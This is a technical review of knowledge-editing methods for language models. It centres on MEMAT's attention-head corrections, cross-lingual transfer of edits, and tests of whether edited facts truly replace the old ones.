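The second control, already suggested for the ranking, is to train the same corrections on random heads. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, ran this test on Inference-Time Intervention, using 16 of the 1,024 heads in Alpaca-7B. When they added vectors calculated from the heads' average outputs, using the heads with the best probes made answers much more truthful and informative than using random heads. When they trained the interventions instead, random heads often did just as well. They also trained interventions on 24 randomly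 chosen heads, one head at a time. Five of these interventions matched fine-tuning the whole model, and none of those five heads had a very accurate probe.

These results may not carry over fully to MEMAT. Wang and Veitch let the strength of each intervention vary with the layer's attention output, which gives training more freedom than a fixed vector does. The heads with the best probes also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, where scores depend on the probabilities of fixed answers, as MEMAT's metrics do.

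*LoFiT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) trains fixed vectors on selected heads, which is closer to what MEMAT does. One of its tasks uses MQuAKE, a benchmark about the consequences of edited facts. The prompt contains the edited fact, after the words "Imagine that", and a question that depends on it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | No corrections | Random heads | Heads with the best probes |
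|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 23.3 | 65.2 | 69.2 |
| Llama 2-7B | 18.9 | 71.9 | 73.8 |
| Llama 2-13B | 25.4 | 67.1 | 74.6 |

Choosing heads by probe accuracy helped in all three models, but random heads achieved about 91% of the average gain. On a task about family relationships, random heads did better than the chosen ones in every model. If MEMAT behaves similarly, random heads would produce most of its gain in magnitude.

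Steering random heads does not always work. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) reports that in three vision-language models, steering random heads failed to reproduce the gains from the selected heads, and most of the changes were within one standard deviation. That study selected heads by their causal effect on the answer, so its result does not support selecting them by probe accuracy.

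A fair comparison would draw random heads from the same layers as the chosen ones, since depth alone can determine whether steering attention works. *Head Pursuit* (2025) does this with ten random sets and excludes the chosen heads from each. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) uses twenty sets, and 250 in two cases that need more precision. If MEMAT's heads were no better than random ones, they would still beat all twenty random sets about once in 21 tries.

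Even if the selected heads clearly beat random heads, attention heads might not be the best place for the corrections. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* points out that successfully editing a component does not show that it was necessary or the best option. A third control would therefore train the same number of values somewhere else. To match MEMAT's 1,024 values, one could choose 64 random directions in the MLP output of each of 16 layers and train a fixed vector within them, with the same loss and size limit.

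In a related comparison, Yin and colleagues tested their head-selecting method against RED, which trains scaling factors and fixed vectors throughout the network. In Llama 2-7B, RED averaged 74.5% on their tests and their method 74.1%, but RED trained about 20 times as many values. Selecting heads therefore greatly reduced the number of trained values but did not improve accuracy. Tamayo and colleagues report no such comparison for MEMAT, so its gains could come from adding small trained vectors almost anywhere in the network.

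## Transfer to other languages

Tamayo and colleagues tested MEMAT only in English and Catalan, and they warn that the results may not hold for languages with less similar alphabets. MEMIT attaches each fact to the subject's name, which is often the same in these two languages.

### Names that share tokens

To see how much the names matter, Tamayo and colleagues used the Jaccard index. It divides the number of tokens that two names share by the number of different tokens in the two names together:

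J = |E ∩ C| / |E ∪ C|

E is the set of tokens in the English name and C is the set in the Catalan name. Suppose every word is a single token. "Toko Yasuda" has the same two tokens in both languages, so J = 2/2 = 1. "Eiffel Tower" and "Torre Eiffel" share one of their three distinct tokens, so J = 1/3.

Tamayo and colleagues inserted 1,000 facts with MEMIT, without head corrections, and compared subjects whose names matched across the two languages (J = 1) with subjects whose names differed (J ≤ 0.5). In the other language, magnitude fell more than success when the names matched, and both fell sharply when the names differed. They suggest that this may explain why earlier experiments found less transfer between English and Chinese.

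The index is a crude measure of the overlap relevant to MEMIT because it ignores token order, while MEMIT computes its key at the last token of the name, which is "Tower" in English and "Eiffel" in Catalan. The index also depends on the tokenizer. If "Eiffel" were three tokens instead of one, the two names would share three tokens out of five, and J would be 0.6.

The two groups may also contain different kinds of fact. Names of people are usually the same in English and Catalan, while names of places and monuments often differ. Comparing names within one relation, such as the locations of buildings, would remove this difference.

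### Relatedness, script and direction

In their survey, Durrani and colleagues conclude that edits spread best between related languages and that a shared script may help slightly. One study they cite suggests that script matters more than that.

In *Edit Once, Update Everywhere*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025) edited single facts in LLaMA2-Chat-7B in English, then questioned the model in twelve languages. They scored the answers by F1, which gives partial credit to answers that share some tokens with the correct one, so a model can score well above zero without having learned the new fact. FT-L, an editing method in the comparison that fine-tunes a single layer, reached only 52.92% even in English. Its scores are therefore a rough guide to the F1 to expect from a failed edit in each language.

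| Test language | Script | FT-L | MEMIT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 52.92 | 95.44 | 42.52 |
| Dutch | Latin | 39.02 | 64.12 | 25.10 |
| German | Latin | 39.79 | 64.82 | 25.03 |
| French | Latin | 39.72 | 61.90 | 22.18 |
| Czech | Latin | 41.81 | 62.37 | 20.56 |
| Spanish | Latin | 39.49 | 59.46 | 19.97 |
| Portuguese | Latin | 39.26 | 58.69 | 19.43 |
| Vietnamese | Latin | 46.21 | 61.34 | 15.13 |
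| Turkish | Latin | 36.86 | 49.15 | 12.29 |
| Russian | Cyrillic | 39.79 | 44.54 | 4.75 |
| Chinese | Chinese | 51.81 | 52.05 | 0.24 |
| Thai | Thai | 36.44 | 36.40 | −0.04 |

Relatedness to English seems to matter. Among the languages with Latin letters, the difference is largest in Dutch and German, the closest relatives of English, and smallest in Vietnamese and Turkish, which are unrelated to it. But the difference is four times as large in Czech as in Russian, although both are Slavic languages, and even Vietnamese gains three times as much as Russian.

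A different script can lower these scores in two ways. The subject's name has different tokens, so the question may not trigger the edit. The answer may also have to be written in the other script. If the new object is a person's name, the English answer is usually correct in German too, but it scores zero in Russian. Scores may also be lower because LLaMA2 was trained mostly on English text and probably handles Thai much less well than German.

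Durrani and colleagues also report that edits in English spread better than edits in languages such as Arabic or Chinese. This is hard to judge because the baselines differ between languages. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, MEMIT scored higher in Chinese after English edits (52.05%) than in English after Chinese edits (45.37%), but so did FT-L (51.81% and 40.80%). MEMIT's advantage over FT-L was therefore 0.24 points from English to Chinese and 4.57 points from Chinese to English. The results for English and Catalan are better evidence that direction matters, because the unedited model almost never ranks the new object first in either language.

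Durrani and colleagues also write in their survey that more capable models give better edits and narrow the gap between methods. But their graph of model size covers only two methods, both of which put the new fact in the prompt and improved as the models grew. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024) found a different pattern in *Multilingual Knowledge Editing with Language-Agnostic Factual Neurons*, where they used an adapted version of MEMIT, an editor that changes the network, to insert facts in English and Chinese together. Of these three models, the oldest, bloomz-7b1-mt, had the highest average score at 74.86%, compared with 73.71% for Qwen2-7B and 66.02% for Llama-3.1-8B.

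The gap between methods was also wider in Llama than in bloomz. Zhang and colleagues' method beat MEMIT by 8.9 points in Llama and 3.0 in bloomz. In a test with twelve languages, it beat MEMIT by 19.5 points in Llama and 9.4 in bloomz. Durrani and colleagues cite this study for a gap of more than 25 points in bloomz and less than 10 in Llama, which does not match these averages.

How well a model knows the particular language seems to matter more than its general strength. In the test with twelve languages, MEMIT averaged 67.77% in English and 12.65% in Thai with bloomz, but 57.34% in English and 49.49% in Thai with Llama.

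### Language anisotropy

A model shows language anisotropy when its vectors for different languages lie partly in different directions. A weight change that strongly affects English sentences may then hardly affect Chinese ones. For MEMIT, this would mean that the keys of English and Chinese prompts hardly overlap.

*Language Anisotropic Cross-Lingual Model Editing* (2022) addresses the problem by editing each language differently. Its method trains a separate network to produce the edits and amplifies a different subset of the parameters for each language.

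Hu and colleagues looked for anisotropy in MEMIT's weight changes. They inserted the same facts into Llama3-8B in Chinese and in English, then compared the two weight changes in layer 12. The cosine similarity was between 0.027 and 0.042, where 1 means the changes point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles. They conclude that the two languages occupy separate subspaces.

That conclusion is too strong. For a single fact, MEMIT's change is the product of two vectors, one that depends on the key and one that depends on the error it corrects. The cosine between two such changes is the product of the cosines for the two parts:

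cos(Δ_zh, Δ_en) = cos(keys, after weighting by C₀⁻¹) × cos(errors)

A result of 0.04 could come from a cosine of 0.2 for the keys and 0.2 for the errors. The errors will differ anyway, because the edits insert different words in Chinese and English. Only the keys determine whether a question in one language triggers an edit made in the other.

Hu and colleagues also compared the neurons that changed most. The Jaccard index for the two sets stayed below 0.32, and they describe the sets as largely disjoint. But at an index of 0.32, the sets share almost half of their members, whereas unrelated sets would share about 5% if each held 5% of the neurons.

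### Adding up one change per language

Lee and colleagues edited 700 facts in twelve languages, and their results suggest that the languages use overlapping directions. If the directions were separate, an editor could compute one weight change per language and add the changes together without conflict.

If a fact has the same key k and target in every language, MEMIT's change for one language moves the layer's output q/(1 + q) of the way to the target, where q = kᵀC₀⁻¹k and C₀ is as in MEMIT's formula. When q = 4, that is 80%, so adding the changes for twelve languages moves the output 960% of the way, far past the target. If the keys did not overlap, each language's output would still move 80% of the way, and adding the changes would do no harm. The complete failure of simple addition in this experiment therefore suggests that the keys overlap.

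The remedy that worked best uses a shared covariance. When MEMIT computes the change for one language, the matrix it inverts includes the keys of all twelve languages. In the example, the total movement becomes 12q/(1 + 12q) = 48/49, or 98%. Adding the twelve changes then gives the same matrix as running MEMIT on all 8,400 fact-language pairs in one batch.

Lee and colleagues tried six rules. The table gives averages over twelve languages for changes computed with MEMIT. Each score combines results on the edited questions, paraphrases, unrelated questions and questions that require one step of reasoning.

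| Rule | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Average | 46.17 | 47.77 |
| TSVM | 55.44 | 55.52 |
| Sum, shared covariance | 59.62 | 61.00 |
| Average, shared covariance | 39.22 | 41.58 |
| TSVM, shared covariance | 50.29 | 55.28 |
| Each language edited alone | 63.85 | 67.09 |

TSVM keeps only the strongest components of each language's change and makes them perpendicular to one another before adding them. It did better than a plain sum, and it was the best rule when the researchers replaced MEMIT with a related editor, AlphaEdit, in Qwen. In that test it reached 58.17%, compared with 68.52% for editing each language alone.

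With only two languages, a plain sum overshoots much less, at most 160% of the distance in the example. This may be why it still worked for English and Catalan.

### Editing what the languages share

Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid such conflicts by changing neurons that several languages share. Their method, LU-LAFNs, uses another model to write 30 paraphrases of each question in each language. They record which MLP neurons respond most often and keep those that appear in every language's list. They then learn a vector to add to these neurons at the last token of the subject's name, training this single vector to produce the right answer in all the languages.

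The model's weights don't change. LU-LAFNs stores each vector under the subject's names in all the languages and adds it only when a question contains one of them. An edit for "Eiffel Tower" can apply to "Torre Eiffel" even though the tokens differ. But the names must match exactly, so a nickname or a different spelling doesn't trigger the edit.

With attention-head correction, Llama-3.1-8B answered 98.94% of edited questions exactly right in English and 83.99% in Chinese, compared with 80.42% and 75.22% with the adapted MEMIT. Editing both languages together did not lower the method's scores, but it lowered MEMIT's average score in English from 68.18% to 58.63%.

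These gains probably depend little on which neurons are chosen. When Zhang and colleagues chose the same number at random, the average fell by only 0.22 points in Llama, 0.13 in Qwen and 0.21 in bloomz. This control is weak, though, because the method selects 67.9% of the neurons in each edited layer in Llama, so a random set of that size would contain about two thirds of the selected ones. With a stricter threshold that kept 5.0%, the method still averaged 70.25%, compared with 74.91% at the normal setting. Comparing that 5% with a random 5% would test the selection much better.

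*MEMLA* (2024) makes permanent changes instead, and edits each fact in one language. It uses gradients to find the MLP neurons that contribute to a fact in each language, then separates those common to all languages from those particular to one. For each group, it learns a low-rank update, a weight change made by multiplying two thin matrices:

Δ = (B A) ⊙ M

The mask M has ones in the rows of the selected neurons and zeros elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies the matrices entry by entry, so the other rows do not change.

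The experiments used mGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter model. After edits in Chinese, the method averaged 65.52% success across languages, compared with 58.46% for MEMIT, although MEMIT reached 99.45% within a single language. The average fell to 61.20% without the update for shared neurons and to 60.86% without the update for language-specific neurons. Removing either mask lowered the average to between 62% and 63%.

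### Putting the fact in the prompt

The largest reported gains come from methods that show the model the new fact along with the question. The model then has to read the fact in one language and answer in another, but it doesn't have to recall the fact.

Wu and colleagues used a method called X-KDE to train a model to apply facts given in one language when answering in another. In the first stage, some training examples pair a new fact in one language with a question in another, and the model learns to answer in the language of the question. Others contain questions that the new fact should not affect. The second stage trains the model to prefer correct answers over flawed ones, such as answers in the wrong language. After training, the model can use new facts without further changes to its weights.

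After edits in English, X-KDE scored between 85.71% and 93.07% in the eleven other languages, including 89.66% in Thai. The average was 89.4%, compared with 77.5% for LTE, a similar method trained without cross-lingual examples, and 55.9% for MEMIT. The comparison with MEMIT is uneven because X-KDE is given the new fact in its prompt, while MEMIT must store it in the weights. *MEMLA* treats the results of such prompting as a theoretical upper bound for editors that change weights.

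Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CLICKER*, need no access to the weights of the model they edit. CLICKER works in three steps:

1. A separate retrieval model searches a list of new facts for one that is relevant to the question. If none is similar enough, the model receives the question without any added fact.
2. If it finds one, the prompt presents the fact with several worked examples in both languages.
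3. A final prompt asks for the answer in the language of the question.

The test of CLICKER used 200 facts per language, with edits in English and questions in German, French, Japanese and Chinese. With CLICKER, GPT-4o-mini gave exactly the right answer 94.50% of the time, compared with 84.63% for ReMaKE, an earlier method that also retrieves facts. In the opposite direction, from those languages to English, CLICKER reached 94.88% and ReMaKE 76.00%. ReMaKE scored 98% with edits in German but only 56% with edits in Chinese, so distance between languages can be a problem for retrieval too. CLICKER mostly removed that difference, but its retrieval model had the advantage of being trained on facts and questions from the same dataset.

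### How MEMAT compares

In their survey, Durrani and colleagues grade editing methods as strong, partial or absent on several criteria. They grade MEMAT as partial on cross-lingual propagation, along with LU-LAFNs, MEMLA and X-KDE. These grades are judgements, since the survey sets no numerical threshold and the studies behind it use different models, languages and scores. Durrani and colleagues also describe Tamayo and colleagues' test of names as a comparison of embeddings, the vectors that represent words, but the test counts shared tokens.

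| Method | Where it keeps a new fact | Languages in which it needs each fact | Languages tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMAT | MLP weights, with head corrections to improve recall | One or two | 2 |
| LU-LAFNs | Vectors outside the model | All | 12 |
| MEMLA | MLP weights | One for the edit, all for finding neurons | 12 |
| Merged MEMIT changes | MLP weights | All | 12 |
| X-KDE | The prompt | One | 12 |
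| CLICKER | The prompt | One | 5 |

Neither the studies of these other methods nor Hu and colleagues list MEMAT among the editors they tested, so their results cannot show how well it would work in Russian or Chinese, or in a model other than Aguila-7B. MEMIT's poor transfer to Chinese cannot show how well MEMAT would transfer either, because MEMAT's head corrections might recover some of the loss or none of it.

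### What the benchmarks can test

Most multilingual benchmarks are translations of English ones. MzsRE, which Lee, Wu and Zhang and their colleagues all used, is a Google translation into twelve languages that nobody revised. MKEB, introduced with MEMLA, contains over 9,000 facts in twelve languages, also without human revision. For *Cross-Lingual Multi-Hop Knowledge Editing* (2024), experts checked the translations into seven languages. That benchmark's questions require several steps of reasoning, so they test whether a model can use an edited fact, not just repeat it.

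Machine translation is particularly risky for names. A translator may render a name in a form that people don't use, or use one form in the edit and another in the question. The dataset may then be what causes a wrong answer. BabelEdits, which Green and colleagues published in 2025, addresses this problem in 60 languages. It takes names from BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary that groups the different names of the same thing, and marks them in each sentence so that the translation preserves them. It is therefore well suited to testing how much an edit depends on the form of the name. Jiang and colleagues object that its questions about unrelated facts are too different from the edited ones to reveal much damage. Their dataset, Multi-CounterFact, has ten questions about unrelated facts for each edit, all with the same relation as the edited fact.

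Hu and colleagues make the broader criticism that translated benchmarks contain unnatural sentences and leave out people, places and works that matter to speakers of the target language. They presented this argument and their own benchmark, CLM-Bench, in a 2026 paper at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. To build CLM-Bench, they had the language model DeepSeek-R1 write facts in Chinese together with English versions, then checked both by hand.

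The criticism is reasonable, but their experiments do not show that translated benchmarks give misleading results. They did not edit the same models with a translated set for comparison, and they say their findings confirm what others had found on Bi-ZsRE, a translated benchmark. Their own dataset also takes its unrelated questions from an English benchmark, and the example they give is about the economy of medieval Europe.

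Their cross-lingual transfer score is more seriously flawed because it can be high even when edits fail in both languages. It appears to be the lower of the two languages' accuracies divided by the higher. After failed Chinese edits with AlphaEdit, Qwen2-7B scored 16.91% in Chinese and 17.02% in English, which gives a transfer score of 99.35%. Reporting each language's accuracy next to the unedited model's would avoid this problem.

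MEMAT also needs sentences that end in the object, so Tamayo and colleagues discarded some of their Catalan translations. Few Japanese or Turkish translations would meet this requirement, because the verb normally comes last in those languages. The questions in Multi-CounterFact avoid the problem, since the answer follows the question in any language.

### A test for head corrections

A test of how far head corrections transfer should separate the effect of script from that of language relatedness. Serbian is especially useful because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. If the corrections work in only one script, relatedness cannot explain the difference. Spanish would add a close relative of Catalan, Turkish an unrelated language in Latin letters, Russian a relative of Serbian, and Chinese a language distant in both script and ancestry. The model would have to perform reasonably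 well in all of them, so the test should first measure how many unedited facts it recalls in each language and script.

Experiments also need to control for the script of the subject's name. A Russian prompt can begin with "Toko Yasuda" in Latin letters or in the usual Cyrillic spelling. When the prompt starts with the Latin spelling, MEMIT's edit is certain to be present at the name, as it is in Catalan, so any failure must come later. The edit may be missing if the name is in Cyrillic.

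The test should also vary the ranking language and the training language separately, and question the model in languages not used for insertion, ranking or training. One run could insert facts in English, rank the heads in Spanish, train the corrections in Catalan, and test in Serbian.

This test should also include the control with random heads from the same layers, and Zhang and colleagues' results with random neurons are another reason to include it.

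The cost is manageable. Suppose that researchers insert three sets of 1,000 facts in each of two languages, and combine four ranking languages with four training languages. They also train 20 random sets of heads for each edited model and training language. At the speeds that Tamayo and colleagues report, the work would take this long:

| Step | Number | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting facts with MEMIT | 6 | 18 |
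| Training corrections on selected heads | 96 | 40 |
| Training corrections on random heads | 480 | 200 |

Testing each edited model in more languages would require no further training. The main result should be the gain over MEMIT alone in each test language, in success and magnitude, with separate figures for names that keep the same tokens across languages and names that don't. If correcting the selected heads helps in Russian when the name is in Latin letters but not when it is in Cyrillic, the corrections transfer but MEMIT's edit does not. If the corrections fail with both spellings but work in Spanish, they probably depend on something that the model processes differently in Russian after the name.

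## Checking whether the edit changed more than the answer

If an edited model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome", the edit may have replaced the old fact, or it may have added a signal that outweighs it on prompts like this one. The answer is the same in both cases, so success and magnitude scores cannot show which happened. If the old fact survives, the model may answer "Paris" again when a user words the question differently, and it may still rely on the old fact when answering related questions.

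### Bringing the old answer back

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new object after an ordinary prompt but the old one when certain text comes first. They tried three kinds of prefix. For the Eiffel Tower, these would be:

- a short Wikipedia summary of Paris
- the word "Paris" repeated several times
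- the question "Is the Eiffel Tower in Paris?"

After MEMIT edited facts from CounterFact in three models, the new object was more probable than the old one for at least 98% of the ordinary prompts in every model. The table shows how often each model gave the old answer when a prefix came before the prompt.

| Model | Editor | Summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | MEMIT | 52.75% | 40.15% | 37.21% |
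| Qwen2.5-7B | MEMIT | 34.52% | 30.73% | 37.04% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MEMIT | 74.21% | 79.49% | 66.30% |
| Llama3-8B | PMET | 70.33% | 66.67% | 39.29% |
| Llama3-8B | AlphaEdit | 72.53% | 68.18% | 34.52% |

Xie and colleagues kept only the test cases in which a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or a third editor, MEND, had already returned the old answer, so these figures do not show how often old answers return in general. This selection should make those three editors look worst, so it cannot explain why PMET and AlphaEdit did worse than MEMIT on Llama with two of the prefixes.

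The prefixes also tend to name the old object. A model might output "Paris" by copying it from the prefix, without using any stored fact about the tower. A prefix that repeats "London" would test this. If the model then outputs "London" just as often, it is probably copying.

Cao and colleagues challenged the edited answer with two prompts. The first states the old fact, so the model could copy the old object from it. In the second, they name only the new object, insist that it is wrong and ask the model to rethink. If the model then gives the old object, it cannot have copied it from the prompt.

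*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tests edits with negation by inserting a positive statement and then asking a negated question, or the reverse. For example, a model edited to say that Toko Yasuda plays the piano should not complete "Toko Yasuda does not play the" with "piano". The study concludes that most of the apparent success of current editors comes from shortcuts, in which the prompt triggers the new object whatever the sentence means. Language models can handle negation badly even without editing, so this test needs the unedited model as a baseline.

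Traces of the old fact can also appear later in an answer. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) compared models before and after editing with ROME. In Llama3-8B, the two versions never began their answers with the same token. When the researchers forced them to, agreement on the following tokens was 54.1%. Some of this agreement is expected, because the first token of a name often determines the rest.

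### How the old answer returns

To find where a prefix acts, Xie and colleagues ran each edited model with and without the prefix. They then copied the residual stream from the run with the prefix into the run without it, one position and layer at a time. Copying at the last token of the subject's name lowered the probability of the new object, mainly in the earlier layers. Copying at the last token of the prompt made the old object more probable than the new one in the later layers.

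The second result is partly guaranteed. The model computes its answer from the stream at the last position, so copying that stream near the end of the model must copy the answer too. Finding which components put the old object in the stream would be more informative.

Using the logit lens, Xie and colleagues found that the MLPs tended to lower the probability of the old object, while some late attention layers raised it. When they switched off selected late attention layers, the old object no longer ranked above the new one with the copied stream. The prefix also made the new object harder to read from the subject's name, especially in layers 5 to 15 of Llama. The old object still ranked below the new one there, so the prefix seems to weaken the edit at the name before late attention supplies the old answer.

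Xie and colleagues next switched off every head whose output gave the old object a probability above 10% under the logit lens. The table shows the average probabilities of the old and new objects after a prefix in models edited with MEMIT.

| Model | Old object, before | Old object, heads off | New object, before | New object, heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 56.90% | 37.36% | 15.68% | 18.38% |
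| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.54% | 32.40% | 12.21% | 26.08% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 55.03% | 37.25% | 13.79% | 22.24% |

The old object stayed ahead on average in all three models, so these heads are only part of the cause. Xie and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen heads, which would show how much of the drop comes from switching off any heads at all.

They then looked inside the heads' output matrices. Singular value decomposition breaks a matrix into pairs of directions, with an input direction vᵢ, an output direction uᵢ and a strength σᵢ in each pair. A head's contribution to the residual stream becomes

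z W_O = Σ λᵢ uᵢ, where λᵢ = σᵢ ⟨z, vᵢ⟩

They selected the 5% of output directions whose removal most reduced the old object's probability. In one head in the last layer of Llama edited with ROME, these directions alone put the old object among the top five words in 62.88% of cases and the new object in 2.27%. This contrast is partly circular, because they chose directions that supported the old object. Removing the directions while the model runs is a better test. In Llama edited with MEMIT, this lowered the old object's average probability from 57.42% to 48.61% and raised the new object's from 17.05% to 21.64%.

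The decomposition also shows why MEMAT cannot easily remove old answers. Its correction ω adds σᵢ⟨ω, vᵢ⟩ to each coefficient λᵢ regardless of the prompt, so it cannot cancel a different old answer for each fact. Removing a direction could cancel them, but the model may also use that direction for facts that nobody wanted to edit.

MEMAT's ranking could favour the heads that bring old answers back, since its probes may be detecting traces of the old fact. Running the edited model with these prefixes would show whether the highly ranked heads overlap with the heads that restore old answers.

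### One mask that reverses many edits

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested whether different edits depend on the same weights. They trained a mask that either keeps each weight in an edited W_out matrix or sets it to zero. Training rewarded masks that made the old object more probable than the new one, removed at most about 10% of the weights, and kept the model's predictions close to those of the original.

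For ROME, they trained one mask on 3,000 separate edits and tested it on 1,700 others. For MEMIT, they inserted 1,000 facts at once, trained a mask on the last edited layer, and tested it on a different set of 1,000. An edit counts as reversed if the old object becomes more probable than the new one.

| Editor | Model | Weights removed from the layer | Training edits reversed | Test edits reversed |
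|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% |
| ROME | Llama-3.2-3B | 10.0% | 90% | 79% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3% | 87% | 68% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% |
| MEMIT | Llama-3.2-3B | 8.8% | 87% | 78% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9% | 88% | 70% |

According to the abstract, the mask reverses 80% of training edits and over 70% of test edits, which is a fair summary except for Qwen. The ROME masks also reversed 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama for kinds of relation absent from training.

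With the mask on, the model's top prediction matched the original model's for 60% to 78% of the test edits. The mask was not trained on the test subjects, so it could not have supplied their original answers, which makes this strong evidence that the old facts survive the edit.

It is less clear that the mask removes the edit itself. Only 18% of the weights it sets to zero were among those ROME had changed most. Setting a weight to zero also removes its original value, so the mask may work partly by disturbing the layer in a way that happens to counteract the edit. Restoring the original values of those weights instead would test this.

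Holmov and colleagues also kept the mask on while they made new edits with ROME. The success rate fell from 98% to 38%, and they conclude that edits need the weights the mask blocks. Many edits clearly do, but more than a third succeeded without them. A random mask of the same size might also make editing harder, but they don't report that comparison.

Holmov and colleagues measured how much each layer's attention and MLP supported the new object, to explain how the shared weights work. After MEMIT edits in Llama, the contribution of attention rose sharply in layers 17 to 22. The mask removed this rise, while the contributions of most later MLPs stayed close to those in the original model. They call the effect "overattention". In their account, the edited MLPs write an unusually strong signal, and later layers attend to it too much, which blocks the old fact.

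A head can support "Rome" more strongly because it puts more attention weight on the tower's name, or because the vector at the name has changed while the weight has not. The paper's measurements therefore do not establish that the heads attend more to the name. Recording the attention weights would show whether they do.

In either case, edits seem to succeed through late attention, as Cao and colleagues also found. A head correction that makes late heads read more from the subject's name should therefore raise the new object's probability, which fits MEMAT's gains in magnitude. But it would suppress the old fact further without erasing it. To test whether head corrections make the edits harder to reverse, one could train a mask on MEMIT's edits and apply it to the same model with and without the corrections.

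Stronger attention to edited subjects could also cause errors on unrelated facts. Holmov and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes such errors to excessive attention to the edited subject. MEMAT's neighbourhood scores show no such damage, but the prompts used for those scores are about other subjects. A prompt that mentions both an edited subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and an unedited landmark would be a harder test.

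### Questions that need two facts

If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it is also in Italy. A model that has fully taken in the edit should answer questions that combine the new fact with others it knows. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, found that success depends heavily on which fact comes first. Two questions about the tower illustrate the difference:

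- "Which country contains the city where the Eiffel Tower stands?" needs the edited fact first.
- "In which city is the tower that served as the entrance to the 1889 World's Fair?" needs the edited fact second, and the tower's name never appears.

GPT-J edited with PMET answered 64.29% of two-step questions correctly when the edited fact was the first step and 2.93% when it was the second.

To explain the gap, they followed the unedited model's computation with the logit lens. At the last token of a two-step question, the intermediate subject (the Eiffel Tower) was easiest to read in layers 15 to 17, and the final answer in layers 21 to 24. When they reduced the intermediate subject's score in the MLP outputs of layers 17 to 21, those layers supported the final answer less. The model therefore seems to look up the second fact in fairly deep MLPs at the end of the question. Editors such as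 MEMIT and PMET instead change shallower MLPs, using prompts that contain the subject's name.

Zhang and colleagues' method, IFMET, adds a second round of editing in deeper layers, using two-step prompts in which the edited fact comes second. On 3,000 questions of two to four steps, with prompts that led the model to reason step by step, IFMET averaged 31.01%, compared with 17.04% for PMET and 12.3% for MEMIT. A smaller test showed that both the deeper layers and the two-step prompts mattered. IFMET scored 28.38%, but only 15.07% when the two-step prompts were used to edit shallow layers and 17.69% when one-step prompts were used to edit deep ones. The gain may be somewhat inflated because they built the extra prompts from facts in the same benchmark.

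Head corrections can probably help only when the edited fact comes first. The question then contains the tower's name, so MEMIT's edit is present there and a correction can help later heads use it. The second question doesn't contain the name, so the edit may never take effect.

*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) instead trains the model to reason about new facts presented in stories. It reports that models trained this way use the facts better in linked questions than models changed with the editing methods it compares, with no loss on MMLU.

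### Damage to general ability

An edit can also harm abilities unrelated to facts, and standard tests can miss even severe damage. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits one after another in five combinations of model and editor. Three of the five fell to the level of guessing on MMLU, while edit success stayed at 100% and the scores for unrelated facts looked normal.

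MMLU can miss damage too. In another of Anand's tests, Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score was unchanged to four decimal places after 1,000 edits with LoRA, a method that trains small additions to the weights. Anand then gave the model passages that contradicted its own answers to unedited questions and measured how strongly it preferred one answer to the other. These preferences varied 36% less from question to question than before editing, so the model distinguished less between passages to believe and passages to reject. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) found a similar problem with Llama3-8B. The best editor came within 1.17 points of the original model on a test built from MMLU questions, but the smallest gap on open-ended questions in the same format as the edits was 16.56 points.

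Results for the same editor can differ greatly between studies. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) reports that its editor, MOSE, preserves general ability through 500 rounds of ten edits. In *ManiEdit* (2026), MOSE scored close to zero on three language tests after 500 edits to Qwen2.5-7B, and two other editors did after 100. *ManiEdit* inserts free-form text instead of short facts, which may explain the difference. Its comparison also favours its own method.

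Models can be edited thousands of times without collapsing. *EngramEdit* (2026) kept over 96% of the original average score on six tasks after 5,000 successive edits by changing only the stored vectors for particular word sequences. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that repeated edits cause damage by gradually disrupting the strongest singular directions of the weight matrices. Protecting those directions preserved much of the models' ability in tests with up to 20,000 edits.

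The problem is milder for MEMAT because MEMIT inserts its facts in one batch. In Holmov and colleagues' experiments, a batch of 1,000 MEMIT edits raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 17.80 to 17.90 in GPT-2 XL, from 7.43 to 7.66 in Qwen and from 9.46 to 10.78 in Llama. Head corrections need a separate test because they remain active on every prompt, including those unrelated to an edited fact.

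### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

Locate-then-edit methods assume that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested this in 2023 on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, it compared the causal tracing result at a layer with the success of a ROME edit there. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

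This result is partly due to ROME working well at almost every layer. It scored 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. The choice of layer probably explains so much because the last layer is much worse than the rest, and tracing had little variation left to predict. The study still shows that tracing a particular fact doesn't help choose the layer for editing it.

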